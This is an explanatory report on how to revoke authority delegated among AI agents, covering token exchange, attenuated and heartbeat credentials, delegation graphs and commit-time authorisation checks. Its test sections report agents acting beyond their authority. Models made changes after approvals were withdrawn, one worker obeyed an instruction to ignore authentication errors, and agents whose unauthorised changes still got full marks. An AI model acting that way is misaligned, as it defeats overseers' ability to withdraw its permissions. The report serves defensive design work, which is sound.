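When the billing customer withdrew the right to deploy, the operator could reach all 12 programs because the company had issued or recorded a grant for each. Agents often pass on powers without leaving such a record. An agent can use one token to obtain another, or create a token for a helper, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily end the new one.

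### Tokens obtained with other tokens

Suppose a billing agent has to run tests on a separate service that doesn't accept the company's usual tokens. OAuth's procedure for this is called token exchange. The agent sends its token to an issuer that the test service trusts, which checks the token and returns a new one for the test service.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. The issuer may consider the old token's expiry time when it sets the new one's, but doesn't have to. Whether revoking the old token also ends the new one depends on the software and how each company sets it up.

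In the example, the agent exchanges its own token, which expires at 12:11, for a test token at noon. The test token lasts an hour. The customer cancels the job at 12:05, and the company refuses to renew the agent's own token, but the test token works until 13:00. Access could continue after that if the exchange also produced a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say an exchange will typically not produce one, but they allow it where an application needs access after the original credential has ended.

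Chiradeep (2026) raised both problems on the mailing list of the group that maintains OAuth. If a user withdraws consent for one agent, agents further down the chain can keep using their tokens until the tokens expire. Those agents may also be able to renew their tokens, because a refresh request doesn't include the original token. Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at AWS, accepted the point about revocation but replied that OAuth already offers remedies. A verifier can check a token with the issuer or look it up in a published status list, and a related framework called Shared Signals can send notices.

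These remedies don't solve the problem by themselves, because an issuer with no record that the test token came from the agent's token will report the test token as valid to anyone who asks. The issuer therefore has to store the connection when it makes the exchange. It can then revoke everything below a token, as seL4 does on a single machine with its derivation tree. Chiradeep also proposes that the issuer check at every refresh whether the original consent still stands. However, every delegation requires a request to the issuer, so agents can't delegate while the issuer is down.

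### Tokens that agents make themselves

An agent can avoid those requests by making the helper's token itself. The Internet-Draft *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format for this. The issuer gives the agent a token that contains the agent's public key. To start a helper, the agent writes a second token with fewer tools or tighter limits, adds the helper's public key and signs it with its own private key.

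The helper presents both tokens to the gateway and signs each call with its own key. The gateway starts from the issuer's signature and works down the chain, checking that the holder of each token signed the next one and passed on no powers beyond its own. In one of the draft's examples, an agent with a one-hour token for all the files in a folder gives its helper half an hour's access to a single report.

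Macaroons also let a holder narrow a grant without contacting the issuer, and they have the same weakness. The issuer doesn't need to store these derived tokens or know they exist, so it can't put their identifiers on a list of revoked tokens. The draft's checking procedure has no step for consulting such a list anyway. Niyikiza calls expiry the "primary revocation mechanism", but recommends a maximum token lifetime of 90 days and advises companies to choose much shorter lifetimes.

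The company can improve on this, because the gateway receives the whole chain with every call. If the issuer's original token records an epoch and the gateway checks that epoch, advancing the counter cancels every token derived from the original. Cancelling a single helper's token is harder, because somebody has to find the token's identifier first, perhaps in the gateway's log.

The gateway must also check which chain a token belongs to. An agent might hold one token that the company has cancelled and another, for a different task, that is still valid. Without this check, a helper whose token was derived from the cancelled one could attach it to the valid one instead. The draft prevents this by including a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the parent token in each derived token. The June version, *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (Niyikiza, 2026), explains that signatures alone don't prevent the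 switch when the same key holds several compatible tokens.

The problem is harder when another company runs the helper. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out requirements for such cases and calls the conflict between offline checks and timely revocation a "central tension". The other company's gateway should be able to decide without calling the first company each time, but it should also check the age of its revocation data and refuse requests once the data is too old. A polled epoch with a `max_age` meets that requirement if both companies agree on where to fetch the counter.

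### A child may not outlast its parent

If nobody can list the derived tokens, the least a system can do is make them end on time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives every delegated permission a lifetime and requires that

$$\tau_{i+1} \le \tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the lifetime at level $i$ of the chain. A helper may receive a shorter lifetime than the agent that started it, but never a longer one.

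This rule is not quite enough by itself, because it compares durations and the helper's duration begins later. Suppose a billing agent starts a helper, which starts a test runner.

| Program | Receives permission | Lifetime | End of that lifetime | Actual end |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Billing agent | 11:56 | 15 minutes | 12:11 | 12:11 |
| Helper | 12:02 | 12 minutes | 12:14 | 12:11 |
| Test runner | 12:06 | 10 minutes | 12:16 | 12:11 |

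Each lifetime is shorter than the one above it, yet the test runner's would end five minutes after the agent's. The Five-Plane architecture closes this gap when it checks an action. It discards expired permissions at every level and allows only what remains at all of them. If level $i$ received its permission at time $t_i$, the power at level $n$ therefore ends at

$$\min_{0 \le i \le n} (t_i + \tau_i).$$

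Niyikiza gets the same result more simply by comparing expiry times instead of durations. A gateway refuses any token that expires later than its parent.

If the customer cancels at 12:07 and the issuer refuses to renew the agent's token, all three programs lose their access by 12:11. The same deadline would apply to a chain with 20 levels, and nobody needs to know that the helpers exist. The number of calls made before the deadline can still grow with the number of programs. At two calls a second each, the three programs could make 1,440 calls in those four minutes, while the agent alone could make 480.

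The rule does not end access before 12:11. The Five-Plane architecture records the permissions each agent held when it delegated them, so that a later change doesn't alter what it could legitimately pass on. If the agent loses the right to deploy at 12:07, the record from 12:02 still contains that right, and the helper can use it until 12:11.

Renewal also becomes more work. If the agent gets a new token at 12:10, the helper's token still expires at 12:11. The agent has to make a new token for the helper, and the helper has to make one for the test runner. An agent should renew its own token before it starts a helper, or the helper may begin a long job with one minute of access left.

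### Heartbeats from the parent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to end a helper's access sooner, even if the gateway can't contact the issuer. The helper's credential can last a day, but it works only with a recent signed message, called a heartbeat, from the parent. The parent might send its helpers a new heartbeat every ten seconds, for example. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop too, and the helpers' credentials soon stop working.

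A call then goes through these steps:

1. The gateway sends the helper a random number.
2. The helper signs that number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both.
3. The gateway checks on its own clock that the heartbeat is recent enough.
4. It checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat, using a public key it stored earlier.
5. It checks that the helper's credential names this parent, and that the helper's own signature is correct.

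Each heartbeat contains the number of the interval in which the parent signed it. Deochake calls this number an epoch, but it comes from the clock and increases whether or not anyone revokes anything.

Let $\Delta$ be the time between heartbeats and $W$ the greatest age the gateway accepts, a multiple of $\Delta$. If the parent stops at time $t_r$, its last heartbeat has the number $n = \lfloor t_r/\Delta \rfloor$, which is the number of whole intervals that have passed. A gateway whose clock shows $t_v$ accepts the heartbeat as long as

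$$\lfloor t_v/\Delta \rfloor - n \le W/\Delta.$$

This stops being true when the gateway's clock reaches $n\Delta + W + \Delta$. Since $n\Delta$ is at most $t_r$, that happens no later than $t_r + W + \Delta$ on the gateway's clock. If the clock is slow by up to $\varepsilon$, the true time may be later by that amount, and the helper's access lasts at most

$$W + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

after the parent stops. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, heartbeats every ten seconds and a clock error of one second, the limit is 41 seconds. Eight helpers making two calls a second each could make 656 calls in that time.

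This is much like a volume lease, in which one short lease covers many long ones. The parent signs one heartbeat for all its helpers, so a thousand helpers require no more signing than one. Ordinary tokens that last 40 seconds would give about the same limit, but someone would have to sign a new one for each helper.

Sharing the heartbeat makes it harder for the operator to stop only one helper. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that helper. But all helpers receive identical heartbeats and include one in every call they make. A helper that gets a copy from another can continue, so the gateway would need a separate way to block it.

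A heartbeat also shows only that the parent is running. If a billing agent finishes the migration on Wednesday but stays switched on, its helpers will still have access on Thursday. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions will also maintain its helpers' access until somebody notices and stops it. Deochake leaves the detection of such an agent to other systems.

### What the heartbeat tests found

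Deochake ran five worker agents on the language model GPT-4o-mini, then stopped the agent that coordinated them. With OAuth tokens that lasted an hour, the workers made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the total of 175 depends mainly on how long Deochake watched.

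The headline comparison, a 90-fold reduction in how long access outlives the parent, has a similar weakness. It divides the hour by 40 seconds. The factor would be 22.5 for a token that lasts 15 minutes and 7.5 for one that lasts five minutes. The comparison also assumes that the gateway cannot detect a revocation before the token expires.

A larger test used a hierarchy of 49 agents: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When Deochake stopped the root, the other 48 lost their access within 16.0 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20. The sub-workers lost access no later than the coordinators did.

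That last result matters because the algorithm as printed checks only the heartbeat of a helper's immediate parent. If the root stopped but a coordinator kept running, the coordinator's heartbeats would keep its workers going. Elsewhere, Deochake says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the tree, so the program he tested probably checks the heartbeats of all the ancestors. A company that builds its own version should check every ancestor too. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass.

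He also told a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The model obeyed, but the gateway refused all ten of its attempts. The paper describes this as zero calls after revocation, which is true only once the heartbeat is too old. When the only safeguards were in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 calls after its access should have ended.

These guarantees depend on the parent's signing key staying secret. A thief who copies it can sign heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator then has to tell every gateway to stop trusting the key, which requires the network connection that heartbeats were meant to make unnecessary. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware from which software can't extract it. The gateway must also have the right public key before it loses its connection. The limit also depends on the gateway's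 clock, and in Deochake's tests a clock that was 30 seconds slow raised it from 40 seconds to 70.

Lost messages have the opposite effect and shut out helpers whose parent is still running. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, 0.15% of legitimate attempts failed. Deochake proposes that parents sign some heartbeats in advance, which reduced the failures to 0.01%. But the helpers already hold these extra heartbeats when the parent stops, so three extra heartbeats raise the limit from 41 seconds to 71. Deochake nevertheless says such measures don't weaken safety.

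The measurements come from one workstation, with simulated delays between machines. They support the timing calculation well enough, but they provide little evidence of how reliably heartbeats would arrive across several regions.

### A helper with two parents

A helper can also have more than one parent. Suppose two billing agents, A and B, have separately authorised the same test runner, C, and C has started a program, D, to write up the results. If the company withdraws A's authorisation of C, C should keep working under B's authorisation, as in Redell's example of a program with two sources for one capability.

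Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore revoke a single link between two agents instead of an agent or everything below it. They draw the delegations as a graph $G$ in which each link $e$ leads from one agent to another that it has authorised. The company is the root. Let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that can be reached from the root by following links. Withdrawing $e$ should end the access of

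$$T(e, G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which contains the agents that had a path from the root before the change and have none after it. A computer can find them by searching the graph twice, with the link and without it.

| Authorisation withdrawn | Who should lose access | Who loses it if the system cuts off C and everything below |
|---|---|---|
| A's authorisation of C | Nobody | C and D |
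| B's authorisation of C | Nobody | C and D |
| Both | C and D | C and D |

An incident may require an operator to withdraw both links at once. The system must then remove both links before it searches the graph. If it instead works out the effect of each withdrawal separately, from the original graph, neither appears to end anyone's access, and combining the two answers leaves C and D running with no valid authorisation. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of two to four links leading to shared agents in random graphs, and combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

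Epoch counters can cause the opposite error. If C has a single token that records counters for both A and B, and the gateway requires both to be current, advancing A's counter stops C even though B's grant still stands. The company can avoid this by giving C a separate token from each parent, so that C can continue with B's token when A's stops working. But C must then pass narrowed forms of both tokens to D, and the number of tokens doubles every time two branches meet again. After ten such meetings in a row, the last helper would need 1,024 tokens to cover every path. Keeping a graph at the issuer avoids this growth.

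Heartbeat credentials also name a single parent, so C would need two of those as well.

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents share helpers in practice by running workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, and 13 of the combinations produced an agent with more than one parent. They then simulated withdrawing links. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another parent, their method kept the agent running every time, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn link stopped it every time.

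Liu and colleagues' method gets a perfect score because it computes exactly what they define as correct. The 320 cases probably include only about 16 distinct ones, because the repeated runs were deterministic. The finding that shared agents occurred in about half the combinations is more informative, although Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves. They also examined 28 public LangGraph applications and found a step with several predecessors in 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted. Those graphs show the order in which steps can run, which is only indirect evidence about who authorises whom.

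The tests included helpers that belong to a different organisation. A system that follows links only within its own organisation missed these helpers in all 880 simulated withdrawals that should have removed access across a boundary. VERA uses signed records so that the other organisation can check the result. The organisation that runs the parent signs each link, and the one that runs the helper signs a complete list of the links it has accepted, so nobody can hide a surviving authorisation.

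VERA determines which agents should lose access but doesn't send out that information. Gateways still have to get it by polling a counter or list, with the delays already described.

The method also assumes that one parent's authorisation is enough. If the company requires both A and B to approve every deployment, C should lose the right to deploy as soon as either withdraws. Each right needs its own graph, as with derivation trees.

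If A has been following an attacker's instructions, the operator may still prefer to cut off C and everything below it, because B's authorisation is no evidence that C is safe.

### What agents remember about their authority

The two-parent case shows why a list of current permissions isn't enough. C may run tests whether it has one authorisation or two, so the list is the same in both cases. When A's authorisation ends, C may continue running tests only if it has a second one.

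Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out how much a system has to remember to get such cases right. Imagine that the company authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent $N$. Anyone in this chain can also authorise an agent further down directly. These shortcuts change nothing about who currently has access, or even about who can reach whom through the links, but each could decide whether some agent keeps its access after a revocation. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts, so at least

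$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different situations look the same today and require different decisions later.

For 200 agents, the exponent is 19,900, so the system may need at least 19,900 bits, or about 2.5 kilobytes, for each right. A simple table with one bit for every possible direct authorisation takes 5 kilobytes. A database can easily store this, but a language model that keeps notes in ordinary text is likely to leave some of it out.

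Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair led to the same current permissions and ended with the same revocation and question, but the correct answer was "allow" for one and "deny" for the other. A model got credit only if it answered both correctly.

GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it could read the full history. It got none right with a summary of at most 256 tokens (here, the word fragments that language models process). The two histories in every pair had identical summaries, so the failure came from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

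In another test, models had to keep their own records. They received eight events at a time with their previous notes, and could keep up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows how many of 96 pairs they then answered correctly.

| Information available | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own notes | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact record of the authorisations | 94 | 88 |

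The exact record always fitted within 1,024 tokens, so the models didn't fail for lack of space. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the instructions described the exact record as complete but said the notes might have gaps, which may have made the models more hesitant about their notes.

The errors came both from Gemma's notes and from how Gemma used them, so better notes alone would not have been enough to prevent them. In the tests where ending one authorisation should also end those that depended on it, Gemma's notes were invalid in all 32 pairs. They could include an authorisation but omit the earlier one it depended on. In the tests with expiry times, a simple program could get the right answers from Gemma's notes in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

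More capable models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a company still has little reason to rely on an agent's memory for a decision that an ordinary program can make from a few kilobytes of data. An agent can also act wrongly even when it remembers correctly, as Deochake's worker did when he told it to ignore authentication errors.

In a final comparison, Choi and colleagues had a program check the actions Qwen proposed against a trusted record of the authorisations before they could take effect. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 episodes, and the program blocked all eight. In another 128 episodes without the check, Qwen also attempted eight, and all of them took effect. Qwen's judgement was no better with the check, and it didn't get a single pair completely right in either set of runs.

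## Why can an action take effect after its authority has ended?

The program that blocked Qwen's eight unauthorised actions checked each one just before it could take effect. Many systems check earlier, so the customer may withdraw the permission while a request that has passed the check is still waiting in a queue.

Suppose a billing agent wants to deploy build 512, a finished version of the customer's program.

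| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:58:00 | The customer's release manager approves the deployment of build 512 |
| 11:59:00 | The gateway checks the agent's token and passes the request to the deployment service, which puts it in a queue |
| 12:00:00 | The customer withdraws the approval, and the issuer raises the deployment counter from 3 to 4 |
| 12:00:06 | The gateway has the new value and refuses all further deployments under old tokens |
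| 12:04:00 | The deployment service reaches the request, confirms that build 512 is unchanged, and deploys it |

The gateway correctly accepted the request at 11:59, but nothing checked the approval again. The commit point, the last moment at which the system could still withhold the deployment, came five minutes later. Engineers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

A shorter expiry window wouldn't have helped. Even a ten-second token would have been valid at 11:59:00, and its expiry a few seconds later wouldn't have affected a request already in the queue. The epoch counter reached the gateway promptly, but the request had already left.

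Let $W$ be the longest time for which the gateway accepts an old grant after a revocation, and $G$ the longest time between the gateway's check and the commit point. An action can then take effect up to

$$W + G$$

after the revocation. With a gateway that polls every five seconds, $W$ is six seconds, and a five-minute queue brings the total to 306 seconds. Polling every second reduces it only to 302. Checking again at the end of the queue, as ACCA did with its trading order, removes nearly all of $G$.

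Jenkins (2024), an open-source project whose software builds and deploys programs, disclosed a fault much like the one in the timeline. A user with permission to start builds could rerun an old build after someone had revoked approval of its script, because a plugin didn't check the approval again. Another plugin had the same fault when a user restarted a build from a later stage.

### Why checking again just before the write is not enough

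Until recently, few researchers had studied this gap in AI agents. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. They judged that in 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They didn't measure how often anything changes in practice, so that figure counts opportunities for error.

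One of Lilienthal and Hong's remedies was to combine the two calls into a single tool, which removes the language model's processing time between them. In the messaging tasks, this reduced the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They call the combined operation atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through. But joining two calls doesn't stop other programs from acting in between, and the maintenance company's agents make 28 calls in 0.07 seconds.

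Acting quickly cannot completely close the gap between checking authority and using it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that holds a lease on a file and checks the lease immediately before writing. The computer may pause the program between the check and the write, occasionally for minutes, while it clears unused memory. The write can also be delayed on its way to the storage server. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

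Kleppmann recommends having the storage server reject writes that carry outdated fencing numbers. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it issues a higher number, which the holder must include in every write. Suppose the first holder receives 33 and then pauses until its lease runs out. A second holder receives 34 and writes to the file. When the first holder resumes and sends its write with 33, the storage server rejects it because the server has already accepted a write with 34.

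Burrows had described such numbers at Google ten years earlier, in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006). For servers that couldn't check them, Chubby could keep a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder failed, so that most delayed requests would arrive before another client took the lock. Burrows calls this imperfect, since a request may take longer than a minute.

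A fencing number is much like an epoch that the storage server checks itself. But a server that receives new numbers only through incoming writes can't detect a withdrawal when nobody takes over. If the customer cancels the deployment and no other agent replaces the first, no write with 34 arrives, and the server keeps accepting 33. To prevent this, the issuer would have to send the server the new number. A current number also doesn't show that its holder has permission for a particular write.

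### Commit-time authorisation

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule, commit-time authorisation, that covers both problems. The service making a change must have at least one complete and current justification for exactly that change at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What must be true at the commit point | For build 512 |
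|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the action has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The release manager's approval still stands |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The program still handles only invented invoices |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first is finished | The tests are complete |
| Binding | The request matches what the approver agreed to | It names build 512 and the right destination |
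| Path | The route the request took is still permitted | Nobody has cancelled the task it belongs to |

The service checks these parts and makes the change in one transaction, which no other change to its records can interrupt. If the customer withdraws the approval before the transaction, the service refuses the change. If the customer withdraws it afterwards, the agent had permission at deployment.

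An agent may have several justifications for the same action. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of them and $S$ the parts that the company's policy requires. The service accepts the action if

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C} \;\; \forall s \in S: \text{ part } s \text{ of } J \text{ is valid now.}$$

An action therefore needs at least one justification that is valid in every part. If the release manager withdraws an approval but a second manager has separately approved the same deployment, the deployment can still go ahead.

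It is easy to write a program that checks something slightly different:

$$\forall s \in S \;\; \exists J \in \mathcal{C}: \text{ part } s \text{ of } J \text{ is valid now.}$$

A check that looks at each part separately accepts an action if every part is valid in some justification, even if no single justification is valid throughout. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The agent receives approval 4 for the new version, but the approver later withdraws it. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3, but it was for version 7.

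| Justification | Approval | Ticket version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | In force | 7, out of date |
| Approval 4 | Withdrawn | 8, current |
| Mistaken combination | In force, from approval 3 | 8, current, from approval 4 |

A program that checks separately for an approval in force and a current version will correctly find both, even though nobody now approves the change to version 8. The edit might have added the customer's request to leave the ticket open.

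To prevent this, the issuer of each fact signs it together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the service requires all the identifiers to match. The version number must come from the record of the approval. If a program instead looks up the ticket's current version and attaches it to approval 3, the identifiers match and the error returns. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases constructed for the tests, so nobody knows how common it is.

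Computer-checked proofs show that in Santos-Grueiro's model, no change can take effect without a complete, current justification. The proofs assume that every change passes through the check and that nothing can separate the check from the write.

### When another service holds the approval

The second assumption is difficult to meet if the approvals and the resource are in different databases, because a transaction in one can't stop changes in the other. Santos-Grueiro bridges the two with a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and expires quickly:

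1. A gateway finds a complete justification for the action.
2. The approval service confirms that the approval still stands. It then issues a reservation that contains the exact action, the resource's version, an expiry time and a number that it never uses again.
3. The resource service checks that the reservation matches the request, that the version is unchanged, that the expiry time hasn't passed and that nobody has used the number before.
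4. In the same transaction, it makes the change and records the number as used.

A reservation works like a very short lease for a single write. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\varepsilon$ seconds of the true time, the agent can use it for at most

$$\tau + 2\varepsilon$$

after issue. With a lifetime of one second and clock errors of up to 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1.02 seconds.

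Like an expiring token, a reservation issued by the approval service works until it expires, even if the approver has since withdrawn the approval. Ending access immediately would require a cancellable reservation or a transaction that covers both services.

To compare reservations with simpler methods, Santos-Grueiro had five language models prepare changes to a ticket, then withdrew the approval without changing the ticket.

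| Protection | Approval withdrawn before a recheck | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket version checked with the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Both services checked again, then the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs. In the last column, the withdrawal always came before the approval service had issued the reservation, so the service could refuse to issue it.

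The added delay is small. Choosing a complete justification added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. Over the whole sequence, the average difference stayed below one millisecond. Both programs used reservations, so this comparison doesn't measure the delay they add. The whole sequence, including the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, about a tenth of the half-second between one agent's calls.

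A very short reservation can expire before the agent uses it. When 16 programs on cloud machines changed different targets at once, about 96% of attempts succeeded with a reservation lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all succeeded with 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same target, only one succeeded each time, even with a longer lifetime, because its write changed the version that the others had reserved.

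### Seventeen faults in agent products

To find out whether such errors occur in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

In five cases, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user of OpenClaw could approve the command to run a script, and OpenClaw would run the script even if someone had since rewritten it. In another case, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026) also describes, OpenClaw queued actions for other machines and delivered them without checking whether the rules had become stricter. The new version checks the rules at delivery, but the other machine carries out the action after that check, so Santos-Grueiro counts this as only an approximate fix.

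In the other 12 faults, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved, and OpenClaw could run a command on a different machine. Neither an expiry time nor an epoch counter would have prevented these faults, because the approvals were still current. To prevent them, the service has to compare the exact action with the approval.

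The collection shows that both kinds of error occur, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the categories and excluded four disputable cases.

### What agents did when an approval changed

An agent might also notice that its approval no longer holds and stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks and five models, whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approver withdrew the approval or one of the conditions changed. Depending on the run, the agent received no notice, was notified, or could ask for the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check authorisation.

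| Model | No notice | Notice | Could ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many of the requests under its rules on hacking.

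The first column partly reflects the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs without notice, the agent had no tool that could reveal the change. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the record, but GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes and Gemma made 13.

A notice helped every model, but it has to arrive in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. The option to ask helped only the models that used it. After the change, GPT asked in 34 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

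Even a model that always asks can receive its answer just before the approval ends. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, a person can approve a waiting action, and the software then carries it out without giving the model another turn. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts in that interval in 23 runs, and LangChain applied all 28 waiting changes. No better model could have prevented that. In matching runs with a check at the commit point, the service refused all 28.

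In a longer test using OpenHands, a program for coding agents, the agents fixed two old bugs in a Python library, tested the code and tried to publish it. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the release service silently withdrew the approval. An ordinary service, which checked only that the target was unchanged, applied all 12 publications from GPT, Fable and Sonnet. A protected service applied none of them, but it allowed all 12 when the approval was still in place.

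The ordinary service didn't check approvals, so its result was certain once the agents tried to publish. More informatively, all 12 pieces of code passed their tests, so someone judging the agents by their work would have noticed nothing wrong. The same problem appeared in a separate test on three customer-service tasks, where four models made changes after the approval had ended and the official scoring program gave them full marks.

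After the protected service refused them, the agents published to a separately approved test environment in 11 of the 12 runs, as their instructions suggested. In the other run, they stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got far enough to publish anything, so the OpenHands test provides little evidence about them.

### What a check at the commit point can miss

A service can check only the facts that its policy lists. If the company's policy omits the restriction that build 512 may handle only invented invoices, the service will deploy the build to a system with real ones.

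Shu (2026) measured this problem with a similar method in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. In the first test, a program changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after approval, which made 4,403 of them invalid. A check at approval time let through all 4,403 because the changes came later. A full check at the commit point let through none of them and accepted all 5,899 actions that were still valid. Checking only that the action was unchanged let through 2,665 invalid actions, and checking only the authority behind it let through 1,719.

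In a broader test with 2,560 attacks from another research project, the same full check let through 25%. Most of these attacks exploited facts that its policy left out, such as where data had come from. Shu also tested a reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's method, which let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and service. If so, the figure is weak evidence against the original method, but it supports the point that the result depends on the policy.

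*CONTINUITY* (2026) identifies a gap between two checks. After a gateway approves an action, another program may convert it into the form that an outside service requires. If the conversion alters the action, a final check can confirm that the altered action matches its permit, even though the gateway never approved it. With a gateway check and an exact final check but no check of the link between them, 65.6% of the paper's attacks succeeded. The full *CONTINUITY* system stopped them all, but its designers had built it for these attacks.

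Many outside services, such as banks and email providers, have no access to the company's approval records, so they can't check them as part of their own transactions. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for agents that use such services, makes its last check when it records the request as submitted. A revocation stops the request only if it comes before that moment. The company can shorten the time between the last check and the action by keeping requests in its own queue as long as possible and checking them just before it sends them.

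A check at the commit point can't reverse an action that has already taken effect. The company can replace build 512 with the previous version, but it can't take back an email or make an outsider forget a customer list. A long job has many commit points. If an agent starts a program that rewrites 10,000 invoices, a check at the start won't detect a later withdrawal of authority. The program must check again at each write so that a withdrawal can stop it partway through.

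## What does fast revocation disrupt, and how can the disruption be limited?

An operator who stops one agent quickly often stops others too. Suppose one of the billing customer's agents starts deleting invoices. Advancing the company-wide epoch counter stops all 200 agents, while advancing that customer's counter stops only four. The other three have done nothing wrong, and they may be halfway through a change to the customer's code. They need new tokens, and some may need a person to approve their work again. If the issuer is down, they can't get new tokens.

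These costs also affect security, because an operator who expects a revocation to stop the whole company will hesitate before ordering one.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Many businesses had connected Drift, a website chatbot made by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy such records from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, every administrator then had to log in again to restore the connection.

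This turned out to be too narrow. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens too.

The same day, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no sign of an attack on it. The connection was restored on 7 September, according to Salesloft's log of the interruption, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). During the ten-day interruption, sales staff could still make calls and send emails, and Salesloft's AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. But changes in one system no longer reached the other, and Salesloft's customers had to reconcile their records before copying could resume. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September.

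The first revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last theft that Larsen and colleagues dated, so it would have made little difference whether the tokens stopped working in one second or 15 minutes. Most of the disruption came later, while the companies were finding out what else the attackers could reach.

### Cancelling fewer grants

Narrower revocation interrupts fewer valid grants. GitHub's emergency controls used to cancel all of a user's credentials at once. *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (GitHub, 2026) describes a change that lets an administrator cancel only some of them, for example by deleting the user's personal access tokens but leaving the keys that the user logs in with.

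The drawback is that the operator has to know which grants are bad, and the Drift case shows how easily a first estimate can be wrong. An operator who is unsure can advance the counter for the whole company but block renewals only for the suspect agents. The other agents then replace their tokens automatically. An issuer that handles 500 renewals a second could serve all 200 agents in 0.4 seconds, so revoking too many grants would disrupt this company only briefly. Recovery takes longer in a larger company.

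### The rush to renew

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents with one grant each, and cancels all of them at once. At 500 renewals a second, recovery takes at least

$$\frac{10{,}000}{500} = 20 \text{ seconds}.$$

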